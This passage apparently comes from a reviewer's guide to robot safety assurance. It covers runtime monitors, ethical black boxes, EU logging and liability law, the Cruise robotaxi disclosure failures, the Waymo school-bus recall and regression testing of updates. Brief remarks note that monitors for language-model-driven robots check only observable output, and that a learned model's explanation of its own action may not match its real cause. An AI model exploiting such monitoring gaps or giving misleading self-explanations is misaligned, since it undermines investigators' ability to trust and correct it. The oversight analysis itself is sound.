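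The team used model checking to prove that whenever the stopping program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a model of the third program lets only zero-speed commands through after a stop order. In laboratory tests, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold.

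In these proofs, "eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit time limits. The stopping program also registers the robot as stopped once it sends the order, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. If the scanner delivered ten readings a second, as the one on Nesti's rover did, a robot moving faster than 0.5 metres per second could cover the whole 5 cm between two readings, even before braking. Runtime verification can handle time limits in other cases. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* reports experiments on a real robot with monitors that checked timed rules and reacted to violations.

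In the Safe-ROS simulation, the safety system stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigator, and some stops still occurred afterwards. Benjumea and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety system is both effective and necessary. The frequency of stops also affects how often the safety system fails. If a stop fails once in every 1,000 times the robot needs it, a controller that causes ten such situations a day will lead to a failure about every 100 days, while one that causes one a month will lead to a failure about every 83 years. A reviewer who has verified the safety system therefore still needs to know how often the unverified controller relies on it.

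### Blind spots, late warnings and hazards of meaning

Safety layers depend on their sensors. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the navigator and the safety system shared a laser scanner and a computer, so if the scanner missed a glass door, both would miss it. The team plans to use separate computers and duplicate sensors in the final version. Even then, two scanners of the same type could miss the same door, so a different kind of sensor, such as a bumper, would add more protection.

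Another weakness is that an ordinary monitor reports a violation only after it has happened. A report that the robot has hit a worker can help an investigator, but it comes too late to prevent the injury. The usual solution is to monitor an earlier sign, such as the distance between the robot and the worker. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a model of the robot to look further ahead. Its example is a rover that must abandon its inspection of a nuclear store if it measures high radiation. After such a reading, the monitor can report that the rover will not complete its mission, before the rover abandons it. But the prediction assumes that the rover follows the model, so it cannot anticipate physical or sensor failures that the model leaves out.

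Limits on movement also do little to prevent harm that involves no dangerous movement, such as delivering a pill bottle to the wrong patient. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, recommends monitors as guardrails for robots driven by language models, but such monitors check only the model's observable output, not its reasoning. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier safety filters focus mainly on things like collisions and whether a manoeuvre is feasible, and proposes checking high-level commands too.

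A maker could add a rule that the robot may release a bottle only if the bottle's barcode matches the patient's wristband and prescription. A monitor could then check for one hazard of meaning, giving a patient the wrong medicine, provided that the prescription is correct. A maker can't write such a rule for a mistake that nobody has anticipated, and a robot that accepts open-ended instructions can make many such mistakes.

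### Why stopping is not always safe

Most safety layers respond to danger by stopping the robot. This is sensible for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping does not guarantee safety, particularly near a hazardous location. The storeroom robot could stop where it blocks a fire exit. If its arm has pinned someone's hand against a shelf, stopping would keep the hand trapped, so the safe response might be to back away slowly.

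A balancing humanoid is harder to stop safely because it may fall if the safety controller cuts its power. If a rigid, uniform pole 1.7 metres tall topples from rest, its top end is moving at about 7 metres per second when it hits the floor. A humanoid would probably crumple and fall differently, but the pole's speed gives an idea of the danger to someone standing next to the robot.

The robot could crouch or sit before the power goes off. However, its balance software would then have to keep working after the safety layer had detected a fault, possibly in that same software. The software would in effect become part of the safety function, so the reviewer could no longer leave it unverified. A maker could instead keep people farther away than the robot can fall, but that would remove much of the reason for having a humanoid work among them.

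### Detecting departures from approved behaviour

The layers described so far try to prevent accidents. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, a preprint from August 2026, proposes a device that would instead produce evidence of how a robot behaved, the Independent Conformance Monitor. It sets out eleven requirements for the device, each tied to a legal obligation or a physical constraint and paired with a test that an outsider could carry out. The proposal also covers humanoids, although no published machine-specific safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance.

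The preprint derives three constraints mathematically. One is that the monitor responds too slowly for emergencies, so the robot would still need its ordinary safety controller. Another is that calibration limits how small a deviation a check can detect, however many readings are averaged. If a speed sensor reads 2% too low, the average of a million readings will also be 2% too low, and the monitor could miss a robot travelling 1% over its limit.

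The third constraint is probably the most useful to reviewers. If the monitor sets its reference for normal behaviour while the robot is starting up, this can disable a check without warning and leave a record that looks compliant. Suppose a cold motor draws unusually high current for its first few minutes. A monitor that used that current as its reference might never report a later overload. Reviewers can look for this fault by asking when the monitor set each reference, and by deliberately causing a violation to see whether the record shows it.

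The preprint reports no empirical validation. Its derivations can establish limits on what such a monitor could do, but they cannot show how many real violations it would catch, how often it would raise false alarms or whether different assessors would get the same results from its tests. The preprint is a reasonable basis for a trial, but not yet for a legal requirement.

Robots could also check whether they are still within the conditions under which a reviewer approved them. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a robot compare a "self model", which describes how its parts should work, with a "safety model", which contains the limits and assumptions from its certification. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot could tell its operator, ignore the sensor or change its task. Despite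 the name "self-certification", the robot could not approve itself for new conditions. *Self-Certification and Safety Compliance for Robotics Platforms*, by Zaki, Flynn and colleagues, later demonstrated a related system on an inspection task in a confined space.

Monitoring while the robot runs is a good way to handle assumptions that would otherwise fail unnoticed, but only if the robot can measure whether they hold. Fisher and colleagues point out that a sensor that reports wrong values at the right rate is often harder to detect than one that slows down. The storeroom robot could weigh each box and detect when its wheels slip on a wet floor, but it has no sensor that could detect whether the worker in front of it has had the safety briefing.

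## Reading the robot's records and incident reports

After an accident or a near miss, a reviewer has to work out what the robot did and why. Witnesses can describe how it moved, but the reviewer needs the robot's records to find out what its sensors measured and how its software interpreted the measurements.

### What a record has to contain

Suppose the storeroom robot's arm hits a worker's hand. The table lists what an investigator would need to reconstruct the accident.

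| Information | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Whether the hand was in view of the scanner or cameras |
| The software's interpretation | Whether it registered a person, a box or nothing |
| The chosen action | Whether the plan took the arm past the worker |
| Overrides | Whether the safety controller ordered a stop |
| Remote commands | Whether a person was steering the robot or had told it to continue |
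| Software version and settings | Which program to examine, and whether it was the approved one |
| Synchronised time | The order in which all of this happened |

Investigators can locate the fault by comparing these entries. If the images show a hand that the software did not register, the fault is in perception. If the software registered the hand but the plan left too little room, the fault is in planning. If the safety controller ordered a stop in time and the arm kept moving, the brakes are a likely cause.

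Such comparisons need accurate clocks. If the camera's clock and the safety controller's clock differ by 0.2 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will appear 20 cm from where it actually was when the stop order came. The order might even seem to have come before the worker reached in.

If the robot uses a learned controller, an investigator may also be able to replay the event by feeding the stored images into the same version of the model and checking whether it produces the same movement. This requires the original images, the model's weights and any random numbers the software used, so a log of motor commands alone is not enough.

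### The ethical black box

In 2017, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, actual positions and decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

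The draft lets the maker decide most of what goes into the records. Each operational record must include the robot's own time, in case its clock differs from the recorder's, and a checksum, a short code for detecting damaged data. But the fields for camera images, motor positions and decisions are optional, so a recorder could conform to the draft and still be nearly useless to an investigator. Once the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

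An example in the draft shows why investigators have to check timestamps. A summary dated 20 April 2022 gives 1 May 2022 as the date of the most recent record. This is presumably a mistake, but in a real recorder it would be a reason to distrust the clock.

A related standard, IEEE 7001-2021, sets out measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for groups such as users and accident investigators. A reviewer should ask which level a robot meets for investigators, because a robot that gives users clear explanations may still keep poor records.

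Researchers have also rehearsed investigations. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged an accident in which one of the role-playing volunteers wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the injured person and witnesses, then compared their statements with the black box data to determine what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A staged accident is a good way to find out which data an investigator lacks, because the organisers know what happened. It can't show how well the method would work when a company has reasons to withhold information.

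### What EU law requires makers to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains several logging duties. Under section 1.1.9 of Annex III, a machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. An inspector should therefore be able to find out on the spot which software version a robot is running. The machine must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration. A similar duty covers hardware that gives access to safety-critical software.

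Section 1.2.1 of the annex sets two retention periods. The table compares them with Articles 12 and 19 of the EU's AI Act, which cover logging by high-risk AI systems.

| Source of the duty | What the log covers | Which systems | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Machinery control systems in general | Five years after the upload |
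| Machinery Regulation | The safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
| AI Act | Events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use | High-risk AI systems | At least six months, for logs the provider controls |

Both of the Machinery Regulation's retention duties exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The AI Act's minimum retention period is shorter, but its logs are also meant to help the provider discover problems.

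Articles 12 and 19 will not apply to machinery directly, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most of the act's requirements do not apply. The European Commission still has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect Articles 12 and 19, along with the articles on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

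The one-year duty also covers only the decisions of systems that perform safety functions. It could therefore help explain why the storeroom robot's safety controller did not stop the arm, but it does not appear to cover why the planner moved the arm towards the worker.

### How much a robot can store

The Machinery Regulation does not specify which data make up the "decision-making process", and storage costs give makers a reason to interpret the phrase narrowly. Four cameras that each record at 5 megabits per second produce 9 GB an hour, or about 53 TB a year if the robot works 16 hours a day. A log of positions, speeds, detected objects and commands, at 100 kilobytes per second, takes up about 2 TB a year.

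What a robot records determines what an investigator can reconstruct. A log without images might show that the software detected nobody near the arm, but the investigator couldn't tell whether a worker was in plain view, hidden behind a pallet or not there at all.

A maker could save video only around notable events. A robot that makes 20 safety stops a day and keeps one minute of video for each needs about 1.1 TB of storage a year. This is a sensible compromise for investigating stops, but it misses incidents where the robot does not detect a person, because nothing triggers the recording.

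Another option is to record everything and overwrite the oldest video. A 1 TB drive would hold about 111 hours, or one week of work. This would preserve video of an undetected collision if someone reported it promptly, but if a worker's wrist began to hurt ten days later, the video would already be gone. A reviewer should therefore ask how long the robot keeps each kind of data and who can order it to stop overwriting. In homes, continuous video also raises serious privacy problems.

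### The Cruise robotaxi accident

The San Francisco accident mentioned earlier, in which an autonomous taxi dragged a pedestrian, shows that good records can establish what happened but help little if the company does not pass them on. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

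| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds before | The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider one |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hit the pedestrian |
| 0.78 seconds before | She entered the taxi's lane, and braking at this moment would have avoided contact |
| 0.25 seconds before | The taxi sent steering and braking commands |
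| 0 seconds | The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its software registered a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds after | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 seconds after | It began to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 seconds after | It detected wheel slip and began to slow down |
| 8.8 seconds after | It came to a final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The software's interpretation was badly wrong, because the taxi had run the woman over from the front. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. If the taxi had stored only the interpretation, investigators would have found a record of a side impact followed by a routine manoeuvre. The software was not good enough for the situation, but a fault log would not have shown this either, since the engineering consultants Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure.

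#### What Cruise knew

Much of the information reached Cruise quickly. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. But they were contractors, and Koopman found no sign that they told the company's incident team that night what they knew.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined who knew what about the incident in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. The taxi had sent a 14-second clip within minutes, but the clip ended before the dragging. Police let Cruise take the taxi back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy. Cruise therefore had the full data, while the police had a video that left out the dragging, the most important part.

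A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available at 2:14 a.m. Nobody at Cruise was notified until 6:28, because the system sent a notification only after processing all the taxi's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company began meeting officials later that morning.

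#### What Cruise showed and said

Cruise planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. The next table shows what happened on 3 October.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Parts of the full video, which kept freezing; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Nothing |
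| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing explicit |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport departments | The full video | Discussed it |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulated paid rides | No video; Cruise staff said the commission had declined the offer | No full account |
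| Journalists | A clip that ended at about the moment of the taxi's impact | Said that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her |

Some Cruise staff recalled telling the DMV that the taxi had gone to a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Few people would have understood from this that the taxi had dragged a person. Investigators could time the taxi's movements to hundredths of a second, but they could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV the next day, even after a forensic examination of the presenter's computer.

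The written reports were worse. NHTSA required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash, but the company's one-day report omitted the dragging. For the ten-day report, a paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition, and the paralegal filed a report stating that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, a month after the crash.

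On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a longer video that the department had requested. It left out footage from the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the pullover. The DMV insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

#### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the taxi's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pullover. Cruise then stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 vehicles.

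The fines were small by comparison. Cruise offered to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission for $75,000. After the commission questioned the offer, Cruise paid $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid a further $1.5 million and had to provide extra safety reports for at least two years. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced that Cruise would pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement to defer prosecution. The company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

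That admission is hard to reconcile with the Quinn Emanuel report, which had concluded ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible. The reports are still valuable for their detail, which includes facts that embarrass the company, but their conclusions deserve less weight than the underlying messages and data.

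### What incident reports can show

A reviewer can use incident reports to find patterns across a fleet. Three reports of robots hitting kneeling workers, for example, might reveal a weakness that no single customer would notice. However, the reports cover only events that someone noticed and judged reportable.

The reporting rules therefore need to be precise. At the time of the Cruise accident, NHTSA's order covered crashes that caused injury or property damage if automated driving had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Without that time window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed over control just before impact. Companies had to file a first report within one day and an update within ten days, and report important new information by the middle of the following month.

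Even so, when NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, two of the four incidents it listed came from social media instead of Cruise's reports. Cruise later reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details to four of them. These crashes were minor, but the corrections suggest that the omissions after the October accident were not entirely isolated.

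Regulators cannot work out a failure rate from the number of reports alone. Twelve collisions in 10,000 hours of operation is ten times the rate of twelve in 100,000 hours, and reports may increase only because staff have become more conscientious about filing them. NHTSA's order against Cruise partly solved this problem by requiring the company to report its vehicles' mileage in each postal area. Cruise also had to summarise important software updates, which would help a reviewer see whether incidents became more common after one. A regulator of warehouse robots could ask for the same information, with hours of operation in place of miles.

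### Access for injured people and courts

A person injured by a robot may need its records to win compensation, but the Machinery Regulation gives that person no right to see them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes it easier to obtain the records through the courts. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law.

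Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. According to the National Law Review, a court can presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

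Courts can also help claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant may then need to show only that a defect was likely. This could matter a great deal for learned controllers, because an injured worker can't reasonably be expected to find a fault among a billion weights.

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, the monitoring proposal discussed earlier, argues that EU law sets a defined legal consequence for missing evidence about a machine's behaviour. This is clearly true when a maker withholds evidence it has, but less clear when the robot never recorded the data or the maker deleted them after the one-year period. A worker who sues 18 months after an accident may find that the decision data no longer exist. The maker could then argue that it had nothing to disclose, although the worker could still rely on one of the other grounds.

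It also seems unsettled how the disclosure rules fit with the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation. The more natural reading is probably that the word limits why makers must keep the logs but doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure of existing data. A maker might argue, however, that it prevents anyone from using the logs in a compensation case.

A presumption of defectiveness can allow an injured person to receive compensation even when nobody knows exactly what went wrong. Because it doesn't require anyone to find the cause, it does little to prevent the next accident, and a reviewer should not treat a court's finding of a defect as an explanation of the cause.

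### Tampering, gaps and explanations after the event

A checksum like the one in the black box draft can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. A stronger method gives each record a cryptographic fingerprint that also depends on the previous record's fingerprint, so altering one record changes every later fingerprint. A maker who controls the whole log could still alter a record and recalculate the fingerprints from that point, so the robot should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an insurer or a notified body. This makes later changes detectable but cannot correct errors the sensors or software made in the original record.

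Gaps are easier to detect if the robot numbers its records and writes one at regular intervals even when nothing is happening. A missing number then shows that data have disappeared. In a log that contains only alarms, a day without alarms looks the same as a day when the recorder was broken. Some gaps have innocent causes, such as a collision that cuts the power. The most suspicious gaps begin shortly before an accident and affect only one kind of data.

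Investigators also have to preserve evidence other than the robot's log. Cruise downloaded its vehicle's data, but Koopman found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve other evidence, such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs. Cruise's incident database could show which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that revealed the dragging. After an accident with the storeroom robot, an investigator should secure the software, settings and remote operators' messages before the maker installs an update or anyone restarts the machine.

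People and software can both produce convincing explanations that do not match the record. Before its meeting with NHTSA, Cruise prepared an answer saying that the taxi had moved again because remote assistance staff had characterised the accident as a minor collision, after which the design allowed it to pull over. But the taxi began to move 0.05 seconds after it stopped, before the remote staff had connected, so their judgement cannot have caused the movement.

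Robots may increasingly explain their own actions. Winfield and colleagues suggest that black box data could help a robot explain to a user who asks why it has just done something, although they acknowledge that giving the robot access to the recorder would break the rule that data flow only one way, into the recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that recording a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the robot follows explicit rules, because the log can show which rule led to the action.

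When a robot has a learned controller, its explanation for an action, such as "I stopped because I saw a person", may be an output of the model that does not describe what caused the stop. An investigator can test the explanation by editing the person out of the stored images and running the model on them again. If the model still outputs a stop command, the explanation is probably wrong.

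## Checking software updates and learning after approval

A reviewer's evidence applies to the software version it came from. If the maker of the storeroom robot installs a new version overnight, the reviewer's test results may describe software that no robot still runs. The European Union's Machinery Regulation handles such updates awkwardly because its safety requirements apply when a machine first goes on sale or into use. A robot sold after the update has to meet them with the new software. For a robot already in a customer's storeroom, the legal treatment of the same update depends on whether the maker foresaw the change and how it affects safety.

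### How a small update can have distant effects

Suppose the robot's camera-based person detector keeps mistaking hanging coats for people, so the maker retrains it on pictures of coats. In a greatly simplified detector, clothing and a visible head each add a fixed weight to a score, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a person. Retraining lowers the weight for clothing from 0.6 to 0.4 and leaves the weight for a head at 0.5.

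| In front of the camera | Score before | Score after | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat on a hook | 0.6 | 0.4 | False alarm disappears |
| Worker standing upright | 1.1 | 0.9 | Detector still finds the worker |
| Worker leaning into a shelf, head hidden | 0.6 | 0.4 | Detector now misses the worker |

If the maker tested the update only with coats and upright workers, it would appear to work perfectly. In a real network, retraining can change millions of weights at once, so the maker can't tell from those changes which other cases the robot now handles worse.

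### The Waymo school-bus recall

An update can also disrupt a part of the software that it doesn't change. Waymo's self-driving cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a mandatory filing, that a new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Tests of the new predictions alone could easily have missed this problem.

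| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such cases identify the cause |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
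| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. It filed the recall 23 days after it finished installing the fix, so the recall process gave the regulator no chance to assess the fix before it was installed. NHTSA had begun investigating because of a media report about one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

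Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had fully deployed its fix. NHTSA is investigating 2,895 vehicles and has not yet established why the behaviour recurred.

One later incident had a different immediate cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car in Austin stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A test for only the original software fault would probably have missed this, because the failure also involved a person.

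The fix may still have helped. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before it and 15 in the ten months after, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because the total is hidden in NHTSA's filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is mildly encouraging, but schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

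Austin's school district could count violations without relying on Waymo's records because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. This outside evidence was important, and few warehouses have a comparable source.

A maker can also narrow a robot's operating limits until it has a fix. In a separate 2026 recall of cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. This precaution is sensible when the maker can identify the dangerous conditions, but it does not show that the later fix will work. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway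 lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Four ways the software can change

Waymo owned every affected car and controlled its software. A reviewer of other robots may have to deal with changes from several sources.

| Type of change | Who or what makes it | Main difficulty for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Planned update | The maker, as described before sale | The description may be too vague to assess |
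| Retraining on fleet data | The maker, with recordings from customers' robots | The recordings may leave out or mislabel the robot's worst mistakes |
| Learning on the robot | The robot's own software, during use | Every robot may end up with a different version |
| Change by an owner or integrator | The customer, or the company that installs the robot | The maker may never hear of it |

Training on data recorded by deployed robots can pass a detector's errors on to its next version. If the old detector labels the recordings, an aisle where it missed a worker goes into the training data labelled as empty. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the labels were checked by people, or at least against data from a different sensor.

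Learning that happens on the robot itself is the hardest kind of change to review. If a hundred robots each learned something every night, they would produce 36,500 versions a year, and nobody could simply add up their operating hours as evidence about one product. A maker can avoid this by collecting what the robots have learned, testing it centrally and releasing it as an ordinary update. It can also let robots learn efficient routes but not how to detect people.

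### Substantial modification in EU law

The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Under Article 18, whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

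Under Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, such a change is substantial when it requires significant new protective measures. The binding definition in Article 3(16) is narrower, since the change must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength. The retrained detector makes the robot more dangerous, but the obvious remedy is better training, which is neither a guard nor a mechanical reinforcement. The change might therefore fall outside the definition even if the maker had not planned it.

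An engineer writing in Cristal Standards' *Responsible Robotics* (2025) warns that anyone who retrains a vision model that affects how a robot moves might become responsible for the robot's compliance. This is prudent advice for integrators, but under Article 3(16) a change in behaviour alone is not enough to make them responsible. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who take on the maker's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

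Planned updates are not substantial modifications, but under recital 32 the maker's original risk assessment should cover them. The regulation does not specify how detailed the plan must be. An entry such as "regular improvements to perception" would cover almost any update and give a reviewer almost nothing to assess. If an update makes robots unsafe, the maker must still correct, withdraw or recall them as soon as it has reason to believe that they no longer comply, but it may not have such a reason until the update has caused harm.

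The regulation bans learned changes to safety settings. This clearly covers a stopping distance, but it is less clear whether it covers a model's weights, which nobody sets individually. The regulation also forbids uncontrolled changes to "parameters" where these could be hazardous. Engineers often call weights parameters, though the drafters may have meant speeds and pressures. A maker's safest course is to switch off learning in any component that performs a safety function. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, the regulation also requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, so a reviewer has good reason to ask for a working way to restore an earlier version.

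### Approving a change plan in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains that the agency reviews the plan as part of the original marketing application. The FDA published the August 2025 version of its guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione lists the plan's three parts in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The FDA doesn't regulate warehouse robots, but the retrained detector can illustrate how such a plan would work.

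| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the detector |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retraining on new pictures of coats and workers, with the same cameras, type of network and purpose |
| Method for developing, validating and installing them | How the maker will collect and label data, which tests it will run, what counts as a pass and how it will release the update |
| Impact assessment | Fewer needless stops, but a risk of missing workers, and the reasons why the tests should reveal this |

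After approval, the maker can release each covered change without a new application. A reviewer sees the method and pass marks in advance, but does not normally see the new model or its test results before release. An inspector may examine the maker's records later. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties, and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

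This seems better than the EU approach in one respect, because someone other than the maker can reject a vague plan before sale. But it still relies on the maker to apply the plan honestly, and a weak plan can let a poor update through. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe versions, and the results are independent. A maker who keeps retraining and tests 14 unsafe versions has about a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore require a record of failed attempts.

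A plan can also let performance decline gradually. If each version may miss 0.1 percentage points more workers than the one before, ten updates could raise the miss rate by a full percentage point. Comparing every update with the version the reviewer originally approved prevents this.

### Retraining the detector step by step

If the storeroom robot's safety controller also uses the camera detector to find workers whom the scanner near the floor cannot detect, the detector performs a safety function and may need assessment by a notified body. Before releasing the retrained version, the maker should repeat every check that the change could affect.

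| Check | What the maker should require |
|---|---|
| Installed software | The robot's version log matches the version in the tests |
| Old and new detector on the same images | No group of workers fares worse than with the approved version |
| Reaction time | The slowest detection stays within the time used to calculate the separation distance |
| Recorded journeys replayed through all the software | Engineers can explain every changed decision near a person |
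| Staged approaches with a dummy | No missed stops in 3,000 approaches |
| Needless stops | Fewer stops for coats and no increase elsewhere |

If the robot's weight, speed and brakes are the same, the maker probably doesn't need to measure braking distances or bumper forces again.

The image comparison is a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. An overall score is not enough, because it can improve while the detector gets worse at one kind of picture. Suppose the old detector misses the worker in 50 of 10,000 pictures and the new one in only 40. The new detector finds 30 workers the old one missed but misses 20 the old one found, all of them leaning into shelves. If the set contains 400 pictures of leaning workers and the old detector missed none of them, the failure rate for those pictures has risen from zero to 5%. The set should include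 every known past failure, along with new pictures that the developers have not used.

Timing also matters, because a network that takes 0.1 seconds longer adds 26 cm to the separation distance in the earlier example. The 3,000 staged approaches would take 50 hours at one a minute. If the detector missed none, the test would show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about one stop in 1,000 under those conditions. Replaying whole journeys is meant to catch faults like Waymo's, in which a change to one component alters what another does. A replay cannot show how people would have reacted if the robot had moved differently, so the maker also needs simulation or physical trials.

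The maker can then install the update on ten robots for 200 hours each. It should decide beforehand when to roll back, or return to the previous version. One confirmed case of a robot failing to stop for a person in time should be enough. The maker also needs a threshold for less serious warning signs, such as the scanner stopping the robot for someone the camera has missed. If this happened twice per 1,000 hours before the update, the maker should expect about four cases in the trial's 2,000 hours, and might roll back at nine.

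| True rate with the new version | Chance of reaching nine cases |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2% |
| Doubled | 41% |
| Tripled | 84% |

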